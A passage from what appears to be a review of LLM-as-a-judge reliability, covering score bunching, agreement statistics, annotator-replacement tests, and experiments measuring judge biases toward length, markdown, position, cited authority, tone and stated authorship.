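Pointwise judges often use only the upper end of their scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, using an existing dataset that marked one response in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8. Two of the stronger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when a judge sees them alone, with no reference answer.

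When a judge's scores bunch together, many pairs tie. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied in another 42.5%, so its accuracy is 50.1% if ties count as wrong and 92.6% if they count as correct. InternLM2.5 20B tied in 69% of pairs. Moving to a ten-point scale cut Llama's ties to about 27%. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in this test, so the results show how coarse the scores are, not how well they match human opinion.

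The judges also gave inconsistent scores to the same response. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings of each response, with the model set to vary its replies. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and some others did so only 40–50% of the time. Averaging the possible scores by their probabilities, as G-Eval does, removes this random variation and most ties. In pairwise tests, this method was as accurate as the ordinary ten-point score or more accurate, by up to 5 percentage points.

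When a judge's scores bunch together, they can hide the gap between human and model answers that the comparison is meant to measure. If the judge gives 8 to almost everything, a lawyer's letter and a much weaker chatbot letter both get 8. Bunching also lowers correlation with human scores, because correlation depends on variation in the scores. A judge whose scores are rarely far from people's scores can therefore still correlate poorly with them.

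### What the agreement studies found

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human labels over 80% of the time, measured as raw agreement with ties excluded. If each side wins about half the comparisons, chance agreement is 50%, and 80% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. Excluding ties also removes many close comparisons, which are the hardest to judge.

Thakur and colleagues chose an easier task so that any disagreement would come from the judges. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges only had to mark each answer correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers. Individual human raters agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time. Of the 13 judges, 11 were language models and 2 were simple rules that looked for an accepted answer in the model's text. Only GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Llama 70B reached a Scott's pi in the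 high 80s (out of 100), and even the scores they gave a model could differ from the human score by up to 5 points.

Raw agreement barely separated the judges. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a Scott's pi of 59. Thakur and colleagues report that judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still give scores more than 10 points off. For a single set of right-or-wrong verdicts, the error in the score can't exceed the share of verdicts on which judge and person disagree. With 95% agreement, the score is at most 5 points off, but with 77% it can be 23 points off, as in the earlier example where every disagreement favored the model. The errors of more than 10 points therefore probably come from particular models' answers, on which judges with high average agreement did badly.

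The same study shows that good rankings don't require accurate scores. Mistral 7B and the rule that checks whether the answer contains the reference text had Scott's pi values of only 66 and 64. But they ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, because their errors were similar for every model. Gemma 2B, by contrast, scored some models higher than people did and others much lower. If a judge is to compare professionals with models, its errors need to be consistent across a wider range of writing than nine chatbots produce.

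Han and colleagues ran a larger test with 54 judges. Three experts and each judge scored 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers. Judges first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 met this requirement. The second requirement used kappa to measure agreement. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and a judge's kappa had to be within one standard deviation of that figure or higher. Of the 36 judges, 27 reached the top tier, with 23 in the human range and 4 above it. The other 9 had a high correlation with the experts but too little agreement.

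The second cutoff is fragile because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts. A limit of 0.5 standard deviations would have admitted 18 judges, and a limit of 1.96 standard deviations would have admitted 33. Language models wrote all the answers, and one of them, Mixtral-8x22B, also ranked first among the judges with a kappa of 0.813. An overall kappa can't show whether it scored its own answers more leniently.

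Results vary more in medicine. Li and colleagues found 134 studies of health care judges published up to February 2026 and compared those that reported the same measure:

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The medians come from different tasks, so they don't show that judges do better on agreement than on correlation. Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics, such as checking facts in a hospital summary, and often did worst on counselling. One study in the review found raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

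Another result in the review suggests that a judge's agreement with people on one kind of text may not hold on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 on altered versions of those concepts. Agreement measured on chatbot answers may likewise not hold when a developer gives the judge professionals' answers.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

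None of these measures has a pass mark that suits every task. A kappa of 0.6 would be poor for checking trivia answers but excellent for judging poetry. Researchers therefore compare how closely a judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other.

Nakamura and colleagues applied this standard to labelling tasks, giving 13 language models the same written instructions as the three students. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. These models agreed with the students about as well as another student would have, whether the task was easy or hard.

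The students hadn't trained together or discussed difficult cases, so a practised team would probably have agreed more and set a higher benchmark for the judge. Human agreement can also be too low to be a useful benchmark. The students' alpha for whether a speech used emotive rhetoric was −0.02, no better than chance, so matching it would not show that a judge could do the task.

Low agreement can come from ambiguous texts or instructions as well as from careless raters. In the more reliable studies, the models agreed with a student about 89% of the time on texts where the other two students agreed, but only 66% of the time where they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity. To test this, they rewrote one study's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models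 improved too. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complex.

When two annotators disagree because they want different things from an answer, clearer instructions won't resolve the disagreement. Averaging their labels gives a score that neither of them agrees with, so even a judge that matches the average perfectly won't match either annotator's view.

Agreement also depends on which human labels researchers compare the judge with. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is the easier test, since each additional expert gives the judge another chance to match.

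In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed part of a patient's message and checked whether chatbots noticed that something was missing. Two independent clinicians marked 50 of the replies and agreed on 74% of them (kappa 0.47, AC1 0.50). One clinician accepted 52% of the replies and the other 70%, while the four LLM judges accepted between 66% and 84%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The study is small, and Afrasyab discloses a conflict of interest as both author and third rater, though the comparison with the two clinicians doesn't depend on his labels.

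Agreement among the judges was a poor predictor of the human labels. All four judges accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

Comparing a judge with a consensus can also make the judge look better than it is, because combining several people's labels cancels out some of their individual mistakes. Suppose three people and a judge each have an 80% chance of labelling an answer correctly, independently of each other. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority of the three 74% of the time, even though it is no more accurate than any of them. This effect may explain part of a result in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), where three people and three judge models rated 200 pieces of text. Individual people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.77, while the human consensus correlated with the judges' median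 score at 0.85.

The opposite mistake, inflating human agreement, makes judges look worse than they are. The 98.5% human figure in Thakur and colleagues compares each person with a majority that includes that person's own vote, while the LLM judges had to match a single person. With three raters and two possible labels, someone who dissents disagrees with the majority once but with both other raters, so people disagreed with each other about 3% of the time, twice as often as with the majority. If people were also compared with a single person, the best judge's shortfall of 8 points on Scott's pi would be roughly half as large.

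### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison would measure the LLM judge and each human annotator against the same other annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this comparison into a pass-or-fail test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They object that the usual measures offer no clear threshold for replacing people, and that scoring a judge against human labels can never show it is better than a human annotator.

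1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and compares the judge's label for each item with the labels of the remaining people. For categories, the judge's score is the share of those people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it depends on the typical distance from their ratings.
3. The researcher scores the omitted person in the same way, against the same people.
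4. The judge gets credit for each item on which its score is at least as high as the omitted person's. The person gets credit in the same way, so a tie counts for both. The share of items with credit is called the advantage probability, ρ_judge for the judge and ρ_person for the person.
5. A paired t-test checks whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost, so the judge can be slightly worse than the person and still win.
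6. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 5 for every person, then applies a correction because several tests give several chances of a lucky result.
7. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three annotators label 100 answers. The test leaves out the first annotator and compares that annotator and the judge with the other two. The judge matches them better on 10 answers, the first annotator does on 10, and the remaining 80 are ties. Both advantage probabilities are 0.90. With ε = 0.1, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.014. If the p-value for one other annotator is no higher, the judge wins against at least two of the three after the correction and passes.

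Calderon and colleagues compare judges by averaging ρ_judge over all the annotators. This average is the probability that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

The test requires the same people to label all the items, which crowdsourcing projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and calculates alpha again, repeating this on many random resamples of the data. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than a set margin, normally 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, for instance, the mixed panel's alpha must stay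 above 0.56.

Judges passed this test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of several prompts for each combination, they passed in 95, though choosing the prompt by its result probably inflates that number. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for a judge to match. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

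Neither test is designed to detect source bias. If people split evenly and independently on cross-source pairs, a judge that always picks the model's answer will pass Calderon and colleagues' test with three annotators, given enough pairs. The judge matches the remaining two annotators better than the omitted one does in one-eighth of the pairs, the omitted annotator matches them better in another eighth, and the rest are ties. Ties count for both, so both advantage probabilities are 0.875. The judge passes even though it gives the models a win rate of 100%, when people give them 50%, because the test compares it with one person at a time, and on these pairs one person's choice predicts the others' no better than a coin toss. Omar and colleagues' test could not be used here, because human agreement beyond chance is zero on such pairs, below the test's minimum of 0.2.

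### Agreement by source

A developer who wants to score people and models on one scale needs separate agreement results for human-written answers, model-written answers, and pairs that contain one of each. Few studies report all three. The studies by Zheng, Thakur, Han and Afrasyab tested judges only on model-written answers. The agreement figures for *GDPval* appear later, with the other benchmarks that score professionals and models together.

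Some education studies measure agreement on human-written essays. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compares human and LLM marks for essays by graduate students writing in English as a second language. On weighted kappa, the human assessors almost always agreed with each other more than with the LLMs. The LLMs agreed with each other far more than with people, which is another reason not to treat the judges on a panel as independent. *Can Language Models Evaluate Human Written Text?* (2024) describes a preliminary test on 100 essays by 32 Korean students. The judge did well on grammar, fluency and the more objective kinds of writing, but the students themselves decided whether its assessments of their essays were reasonable, so the test had no independent marker.

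Comparing such results with those for chatbot answers wouldn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because the studies also differ in task, scale, judge and raters.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, is the only agreement study described here that reports results separately for human-written and model-written solutions to the same kind of task. Reviewers marked 30 human-written and 15 model-written solutions without knowing the source of each, and the researchers correlated the judge's scores with the reviewers' average on each criterion. On some criteria, the judge gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score, which makes the correlation undefined. Bunched scores can therefore affect measured agreement more for one source than for the other.

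The samples are also small. If the true correlation were around 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 0.5 to 0.9 with 15 solutions and from about 0.6 to 0.9 with 30, so only a very large difference between the sources would be detectable. *BenGER* also scores each solution separately, so its agreement figures don't cover direct comparisons between a human-written and a model-written solution.

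Splitting the correlation by source isn't enough to detect a judge that favors one source. Suppose people give five human-written answers the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and give five model-written answers the same five scores. The judge matches people's scores for the human-written answers but adds 2 points to each score for the model-written ones. Its correlation with people's scores is 1.00 within each group and 0.82 across all ten answers, which is above the 0.80 threshold that Han and colleagues set. Yet the judge scores the model-written answers 2 points higher on average than the human-written ones, while people score the two groups equally.

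To measure the judge's error on each source, the researcher subtracts the average human score from the judge's average score. In the example, the difference is 0 for human-written answers and 2 for model-written ones, so the judge favors the models by 2 points. For cross-source pairs, the earlier comparison of the judge's win rate with the raters' shows whether the judge favors one source.

The same people have to rate both the human-written and the model-written answers. Afrasyab's two clinicians differed by 18 percentage points in the share of replies they accepted. If one had marked the doctors' answers and the other the chatbots', that difference in strictness would have looked like the LLM judge's bias toward one source.

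## Experiments that change one feature of an answer

Agreement figures can show that a judge and its human raters differ, but not why. To find a cause, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the content the same, and have the judge score it again. On the ice question, they could put the teacher's two sentences under a bold heading. If the score goes up, the heading raised it, since the physics hasn't changed.

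Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this design in CALM, which covers 12 judge biases. GPT-4o rewrites an answer, or the test adds a line to the judge's prompt, and the judge rules on both versions. The *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Because judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, the researchers also ran the unaltered pairs twice and called the share of matching verdicts the *consistency rate*. GPT-4-Turbo kept 82% of its verdicts after the order of the answers was swapped, but only 86% when nothing had changed, so the first figure alone would overstate its position bias. Order had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, which kept 78% of its verdicts after the swap and 93% without it.

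Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a harder test called JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs in which people had marked the better answer. For most features of the text, they then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to add the feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. If a judge is right on 400 pairs and gets 40 of those wrong after the change, the rate is 10%.

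| Judge | Length | Layout | Cited authority | Confident wording | Emotional tone | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 41% | 28% | 35% | 22% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 3% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 11% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 6% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 12% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 25% |
| Prometheus 7B, a fine-tuned judge | 51% | 53% | 63% | 68% | 51% | 31% |
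| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B), a reward model | 16% | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% | – |

These rates include ordinary inconsistency, because Zhou and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline as CALM allows. The rates may also have been lowered by a filter, which kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer that people had preferred. The filter was meant to remove rewrites that had damaged the content, but it probably also removed some pairs in which the added feature was most persuasive. All the judges in the table are at least a year old, so the figures are a better guide to which features matter than to how today's models behave.

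### Position

Soumik's 2026 comparison of nine mitigation strategies found almost no position bias. (It shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues.) Soumik gave two identical answers to five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second never exceeded 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1.

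Judges are likely to call two identical texts a tie, however, so this test can't show whether order changes the verdict when two different answers are close in quality. On 400 pairs from MT-bench, GPT-4o declared a tie in 4% of cases when it saw each pair in one order. When Soumik ran both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the figure rose to 21%. CALM also found that order affects verdicts more when there are more answers. With three or four to choose from, most judges gave the same verdict less than half the time after the order changed.

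The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did. On MT-bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges gained less, and their gains could be due to chance. On LLMBar, a collection of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, it lowered agreement for every judge, by up to 11 points. The difference is probably due to the extra ties this method produces. People had called 24% of the MT-bench pairs ties, so the extra ties were often correct there, but a tie is always wrong on LLMBar.

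Position bias is the easiest of these biases to keep out of a comparison between people and models, because the tester controls the order of the answers. If a judge favors the first answer and the professional's answer always comes first, the judge will appear to prefer professionals. Randomizing the order makes the bias help both sources equally.

### Length

To test the effect of length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. A single correction for length would be wrong for some of these judges.

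Preferring a longer answer is reasonable when it contains more. Soumik tested whether judges do this by cutting 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Llama and the Gemini models can thus detect missing content, but they also favor padded answers.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, reported larger effects from a more drastic change. They paired wrong maths solutions of about 139 tokens with only the correct final answers, which took about two tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the correct answer only 23% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. But the short answers also left out the working, so the results could reflect a preference for length, for visible reasoning, or for both.

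No strategy in the comparison reduced the preference for length across all the judges. When Soumik told the judges to analyse the answers step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

### Markdown and layout

Chatbots often format their replies in markdown, which uses plain-text symbols to mark headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik wrote the same content in markdown and in plain prose for 50 questions, and showed each pair to five LLM judges in both orders. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For four of the five judges, this was the largest or nearly the largest bias in the study.

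The preference for markdown depends on the subject. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini's preference fell to +0.25 and Claude's disappeared, while GPT-4o preferred prose. A numbered derivation may be easier to follow than a paragraph, so part of the effect could be good judgment.

To check whether readers share the judges' preferences, Soumik and a volunteer therefore read 30 of the pairs and chose from each the version they would rather read and use.

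| Reader or judge | Chose markdown |
|---|---|
| Two human readers together | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two readers. The readers chose it 63% and 50% of the time, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people with no clear preference would.

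The gaps for the Gemini models and Claude are too large to be due to chance in a sample of 30 pairs. Llama's 17-point gap could be, although it chose plain prose only once and called the remaining pairs ties, so its preference for markdown was stronger than 73% suggests. The bigger weakness is that there were only two human readers. Soumik's 13-point margin of error for the human figure accounts for chance variation across 60 choices, but not for differences between readers. One of the two had also designed the test, and shuffling the order couldn't blind him because he could see which version had headings. The check is good evidence that three judges liked markdown far more than these two readers did. It can't be used to work out how much to subtract from a benchmark's results, because two other readers might have chosen markdown 40% or 75% of the time.

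Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A method that combined a rubric, step-by-step analysis and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-bench from 58% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark, but it also raised Claude's preference for markdown slightly, to +0.73. A developer who chose Claude's prompt by agreement alone would therefore have picked one that favored markdown more. Soumik recommends removing the formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it, but none of the nine strategies did either.

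### Cited authority and tone

CALM tests the effect of cited authority by adding an invented reference to an answer, such as a book with a plausible title and page number. GPT-4o kept 79% of its verdicts, compared with 93% when the answers were unchanged, and Claude 3.5 kept 87%, compared with 92%. Invented books and quotations changed verdicts more than invented web addresses did. In JudgeBiasBench, a false appeal to authority overturned between 3% and 11% of correct verdicts by the four stronger prompted judges in the table, but 63% of Prometheus's.

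A citation is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a heading, because it implies that evidence exists, and someone who can't look it up might reasonably give it some credit. Neither benchmark measured how people react to the same invented references, so their results don't show how much of the effect departs from human judgment.

To test tone, CALM uses GPT-4o to rewrite an answer so that it expresses an emotion such as cheerfulness, sadness, anger or fear. This was one of its most effective changes. Five of the six judges kept only 65–70% of their verdicts, compared with at least 97% on unaltered pairs. The judges generally marked emotional answers down, fearful ones the most and cheerful ones the least. The low rates for emotional tone in JudgeBiasBench fit this pattern. JudgeBiasBench adds the emotion to the worse answer, so marking emotional answers down makes a judge more likely to choose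 correctly.

Ye and colleagues also tested a warning system, in which a model looks for bias in a judging prompt before the judging starts. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 each detected invented authorities in 84% of cases. GPT-4-Turbo detected emotional wording in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 72%. These figures measure only detection, and a judge that detects an invented authority may still be influenced by it.

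### Training a judge to ignore a cue

Zhou and colleagues tried to train a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, out of its biases. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that were longer, more confident or better laid out, and rewarded the judge for rejecting them. The share of correct verdicts that the biases overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the extra answers reduced it only to 20.7%, so most of the improvement came from those answers.

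The judge may have learned to penalize these features instead of ignoring them. After training, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones, even though the altered pairs should be harder and were harder for the other judges in the same comparison. In most of the altered pairs, as in training, the worse answer has the feature, so a judge that penalizes length and confidence scores well. If model-written answers tend to be longer than human-written ones, such a judge would be biased against them instead of in their favor.

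Yang, Bao and colleagues tested for this problem. They trained a separate model to read a judge's verdict, decide whether it was biased and send it back for reconsideration. The accuracy of a version trained only on yes-or-no labels fell to zero on a new set of pairs in which the longer answer was always correct. A version also trained on written explanations remained accurate. With its help, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the two-token correct answer 87% of the time, up from 23%. A developer who trains a judge against a cue should run the same check, using pairs in which the better answer has the cue.

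### The wording of the scoring prompt

Changing the scoring prompt can also change the score of an identical answer. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed three parts of a five-point pointwise prompt: the order in which it listed the score levels, the symbols for the scores, and the mark attached to a reference answer. They then measured how well each judge's scores correlated with reference scores from people or GPT-4.1.

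Changing the order of the score levels or the symbols for them had little effect on GPT-4o, whose correlations stayed within about 0.03 of their original values. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 raised its correlations slightly in most tests, as did using Roman numerals. Smaller judges were less stable. Qwen3 8B's rank correlation with GPT-4.1 on one set of 320 responses fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the levels appeared in random order.

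Reference answers had a larger effect. When the prompt included one with a mark from 1 to 4, several judges gave marks close to the reference's. A reference with full marks didn't pull scores this way and produced the best agreement with people. Li, Dou and colleagues also suggest averaging over several versions of the prompt, though they didn't test this.

Example verdicts in the prompt also influence a judge's decisions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers showed a judge sample decisions before asking it to accept or reject new answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the human consensus did. An equally large majority of rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples is a sensible precaution, but the judge agreed poorly with people in every version, with a kappa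 of at most 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the human annotators.

A prompt that shifts all scores equally doesn't change the gap between human-written and model-written answers, but a prompt whose wording favors one source does. A chatbot-written reference answer could change the gap if the judge rewards answers for resembling it. Li, Dou and colleagues didn't compare the two sources.

### Stated authorship

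Researchers can change an answer's stated author while keeping its text the same. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, did this with four texts he had written without help from a language model: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer on economics and an extract from a book. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing from 0 to 10. Each text was given six filenames in turn, "Document" alone and "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He repeated every combination of text, filename and model 152 times, collecting 10,944 scores.

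| Average change in score | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's name, compared with "Sergey" or no name | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| The judge's own family, compared with rival models | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| A rival model, compared with no name | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| "Chen", compared with "Sergey" | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The average effects are small and differ in direction between judges. GPT and Gemini gave lower scores to texts labeled with a model's name, while Claude gave higher ones. Only Gemini favored its own model family, and only slightly.

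Effects on single texts could be much larger than these averages. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but the book extract 0.56 points lower and the chess piece 0.49 lower. Popov reports a standard error of 0.02 for the average of −0.10, which reflects the many repetitions, but repeating a prompt doesn't add new texts. If the four texts count as a sample of texts in general, the standard error is about 0.3, and the average is almost no help in predicting how Claude would treat a fifth.

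How a judge receives the text also matters. In Popov's main experiment, which put the filename inside the prompt, Claude's name raised its average score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In other software, with the text again in the prompt, the name made no difference. When he uploaded the text as a file, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. In a second study of 90 model-written texts, he detected some preference for a judge's own model family, and there were still effects that varied from text to text.

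Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a more consistent pattern with labels that named no model. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a list of 200, then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, writing style couldn't influence the scores. The researchers paired each judge's own sets with other models' sets that the judge had rated about equally, and showed each set with the label "your own selection" or "another language model".

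Sets with the "own" label averaged about 4.9 and sets with the "other" label about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with no label, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. The experiment didn't label any set as a human's choice or test prose, so it doesn't show whether a judge would give a letter a lower score because a lawyer wrote it.

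Labels that name people can have strong effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked language models to rate their agreement with statements. The models largely gave the same ratings when they didn't know the source. When the prompt attributed a statement to a Chinese person, agreement fell in every model, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, which comes from a Chinese company. Popov found much smaller effects for "Chen", perhaps partly because judging the quality of an answer differs from agreeing with a statement.

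Chae and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of author labels. In an experiment by Saraf and colleagues, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude seemed to favor itself and Gemini to score itself lower. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges rated text highest when it was labeled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. These findings and Popov's suggest that no general rule predicts which label gets the highest scores, so a developer would have to test the particular judge and prompt.

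Designers of most benchmarks can hide who wrote each answer. They should remove explicit labels, filenames, signatures, and phrases such as "as an AI model". Human raters also react to labels, so they need the same blinding. Blinding can't stop a judge from responding to an answer's style, including any resemblance to the judge's own.

### When a feature bias becomes a source bias

A judge's taste for some feature creates source bias only if human-written and model-written answers differ in that feature, and only to the extent that people don't share the taste. Suppose a judge compares answers of equal content and picks the markdown version 84% of the time, which is what Claude Sonnet 4's preference of +0.68 means if ties count as half a win. Suppose also that 90% of the models' answers use markdown and only 10% of the professionals' do. In 81% of randomly matched pairs, only the model's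 answer has markdown. In 1%, only the professional's does, and in the remaining 18% the two have the same format. The models then win

0.81 × 0.84 + 0.01 × 0.16 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 77%

of the comparisons. Readers who choose markdown 57% of the time, like Soumik's two, would give the models 56%. The source bias is about 21 points. If half the answers from each source used markdown, the judge would give the models 50% and the bias would vanish, though its taste for markdown hadn't changed.

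Length and layout are the features most likely to differ between human and model answers. A chatbot often answers a short question with several paragraphs and a list, while a doctor or lawyer replying to a message may type a few plain sentences. The difference depends heavily on the task, and a professional report may be as long and as carefully formatted as a model's. Tone and citations could favor either source. A person may sound more worried or irritated than a chatbot, which judges in CALM tended to mark down, and may cite more or fewer authorities. Benchmark builders can measure most of these differences in their own data by counting words, headings, lists and references for each source.

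These experiments show that changing one feature of an answer can change a judge's verdict, but they can't predict how far off a real comparison is. The researchers chose the size of each change. Soumik's expanded answers were nearly three times as long as the originals, while answers in an actual benchmark might differ in length by 20%. The effect may also depend on the quality of the answers. Ye and colleagues found weaker effects on factual questions than on ordinary preference pairs, and suggest that a clear difference in quality leaves less room for bias. Real answers also differ in several features at once, and two biases may reinforce each other or cancel out.

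Applying the results to human writing is also a problem, because language models wrote Soumik's test answers and the factual pairs in CALM, and did most of the rewriting in these studies. If a researcher asks GPT-4o to put a teacher's answer into markdown, GPT-4o may also change the wording, and the result is then no longer purely human-written. Adding headings by hand or with a simple program avoids this, but there is no equally simple way to make an answer longer or more confident.

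### Adjusting for style

Instead of changing the answers or the prompt, an analyst can adjust the results. Some benchmarks, such as HealthBench Professional, subtract points for length. A more general method, *style control*, adds measured features to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the model becomes

P(judge picks i's answer over j's) = σ(q_i − q_j + β(ℓ_i − ℓ_j)),

where q_i is the quality score of a whole system or group of professionals, ℓ_i is the length of the answer in that comparison, and β is the extra credit for each unit of length. Headings, lists and bold type can each have a similar term. Soumik cites a 2024 method by Dubois and colleagues, length-controlled win rates, which applies this idea to length.

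The impossibility result of Xu and colleagues applies when every answer has its own quality score. Style control avoids it by giving each system one score for all its answers. If a chatbot's longer answers beat the same opponents more often than its shorter ones do, the analyst attributes the difference to β. If the longer answers are in fact better, the correction removes real quality too.

The adjusted result also measures something different from what a benchmark usually measures. Suppose a judge picks a model's answers over professionals' 73% of the time, a gap of 1 in q, and each model answer is 200 words longer. If β is 0.4 per 100 words, length accounts for 0.8 of the gap. The remaining 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of 55%, the estimated rate if both sides' answers were the same length. But people may value some of that length. If their β is 0.3 per 100 words, the judge's excess is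 only 0.1 per 100 words, and removing it leaves a gap of 0.8, or a win rate of 69%. An analyst who wants to remove only source bias, and not every effect of length, therefore needs human choices as well as the judge's.

Style control is also weakest where human and model answers differ most in style. If every model answer is exactly 200 words longer than the professional's, the cross-source pairs can't separate the effect of length from a difference in quality. The estimate of β then has to come from same-source pairs, which assumes that the judge rewards an extra hundred words equally whether a professional or a model wrote them.

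## Studies in which people and judges compare human and model text

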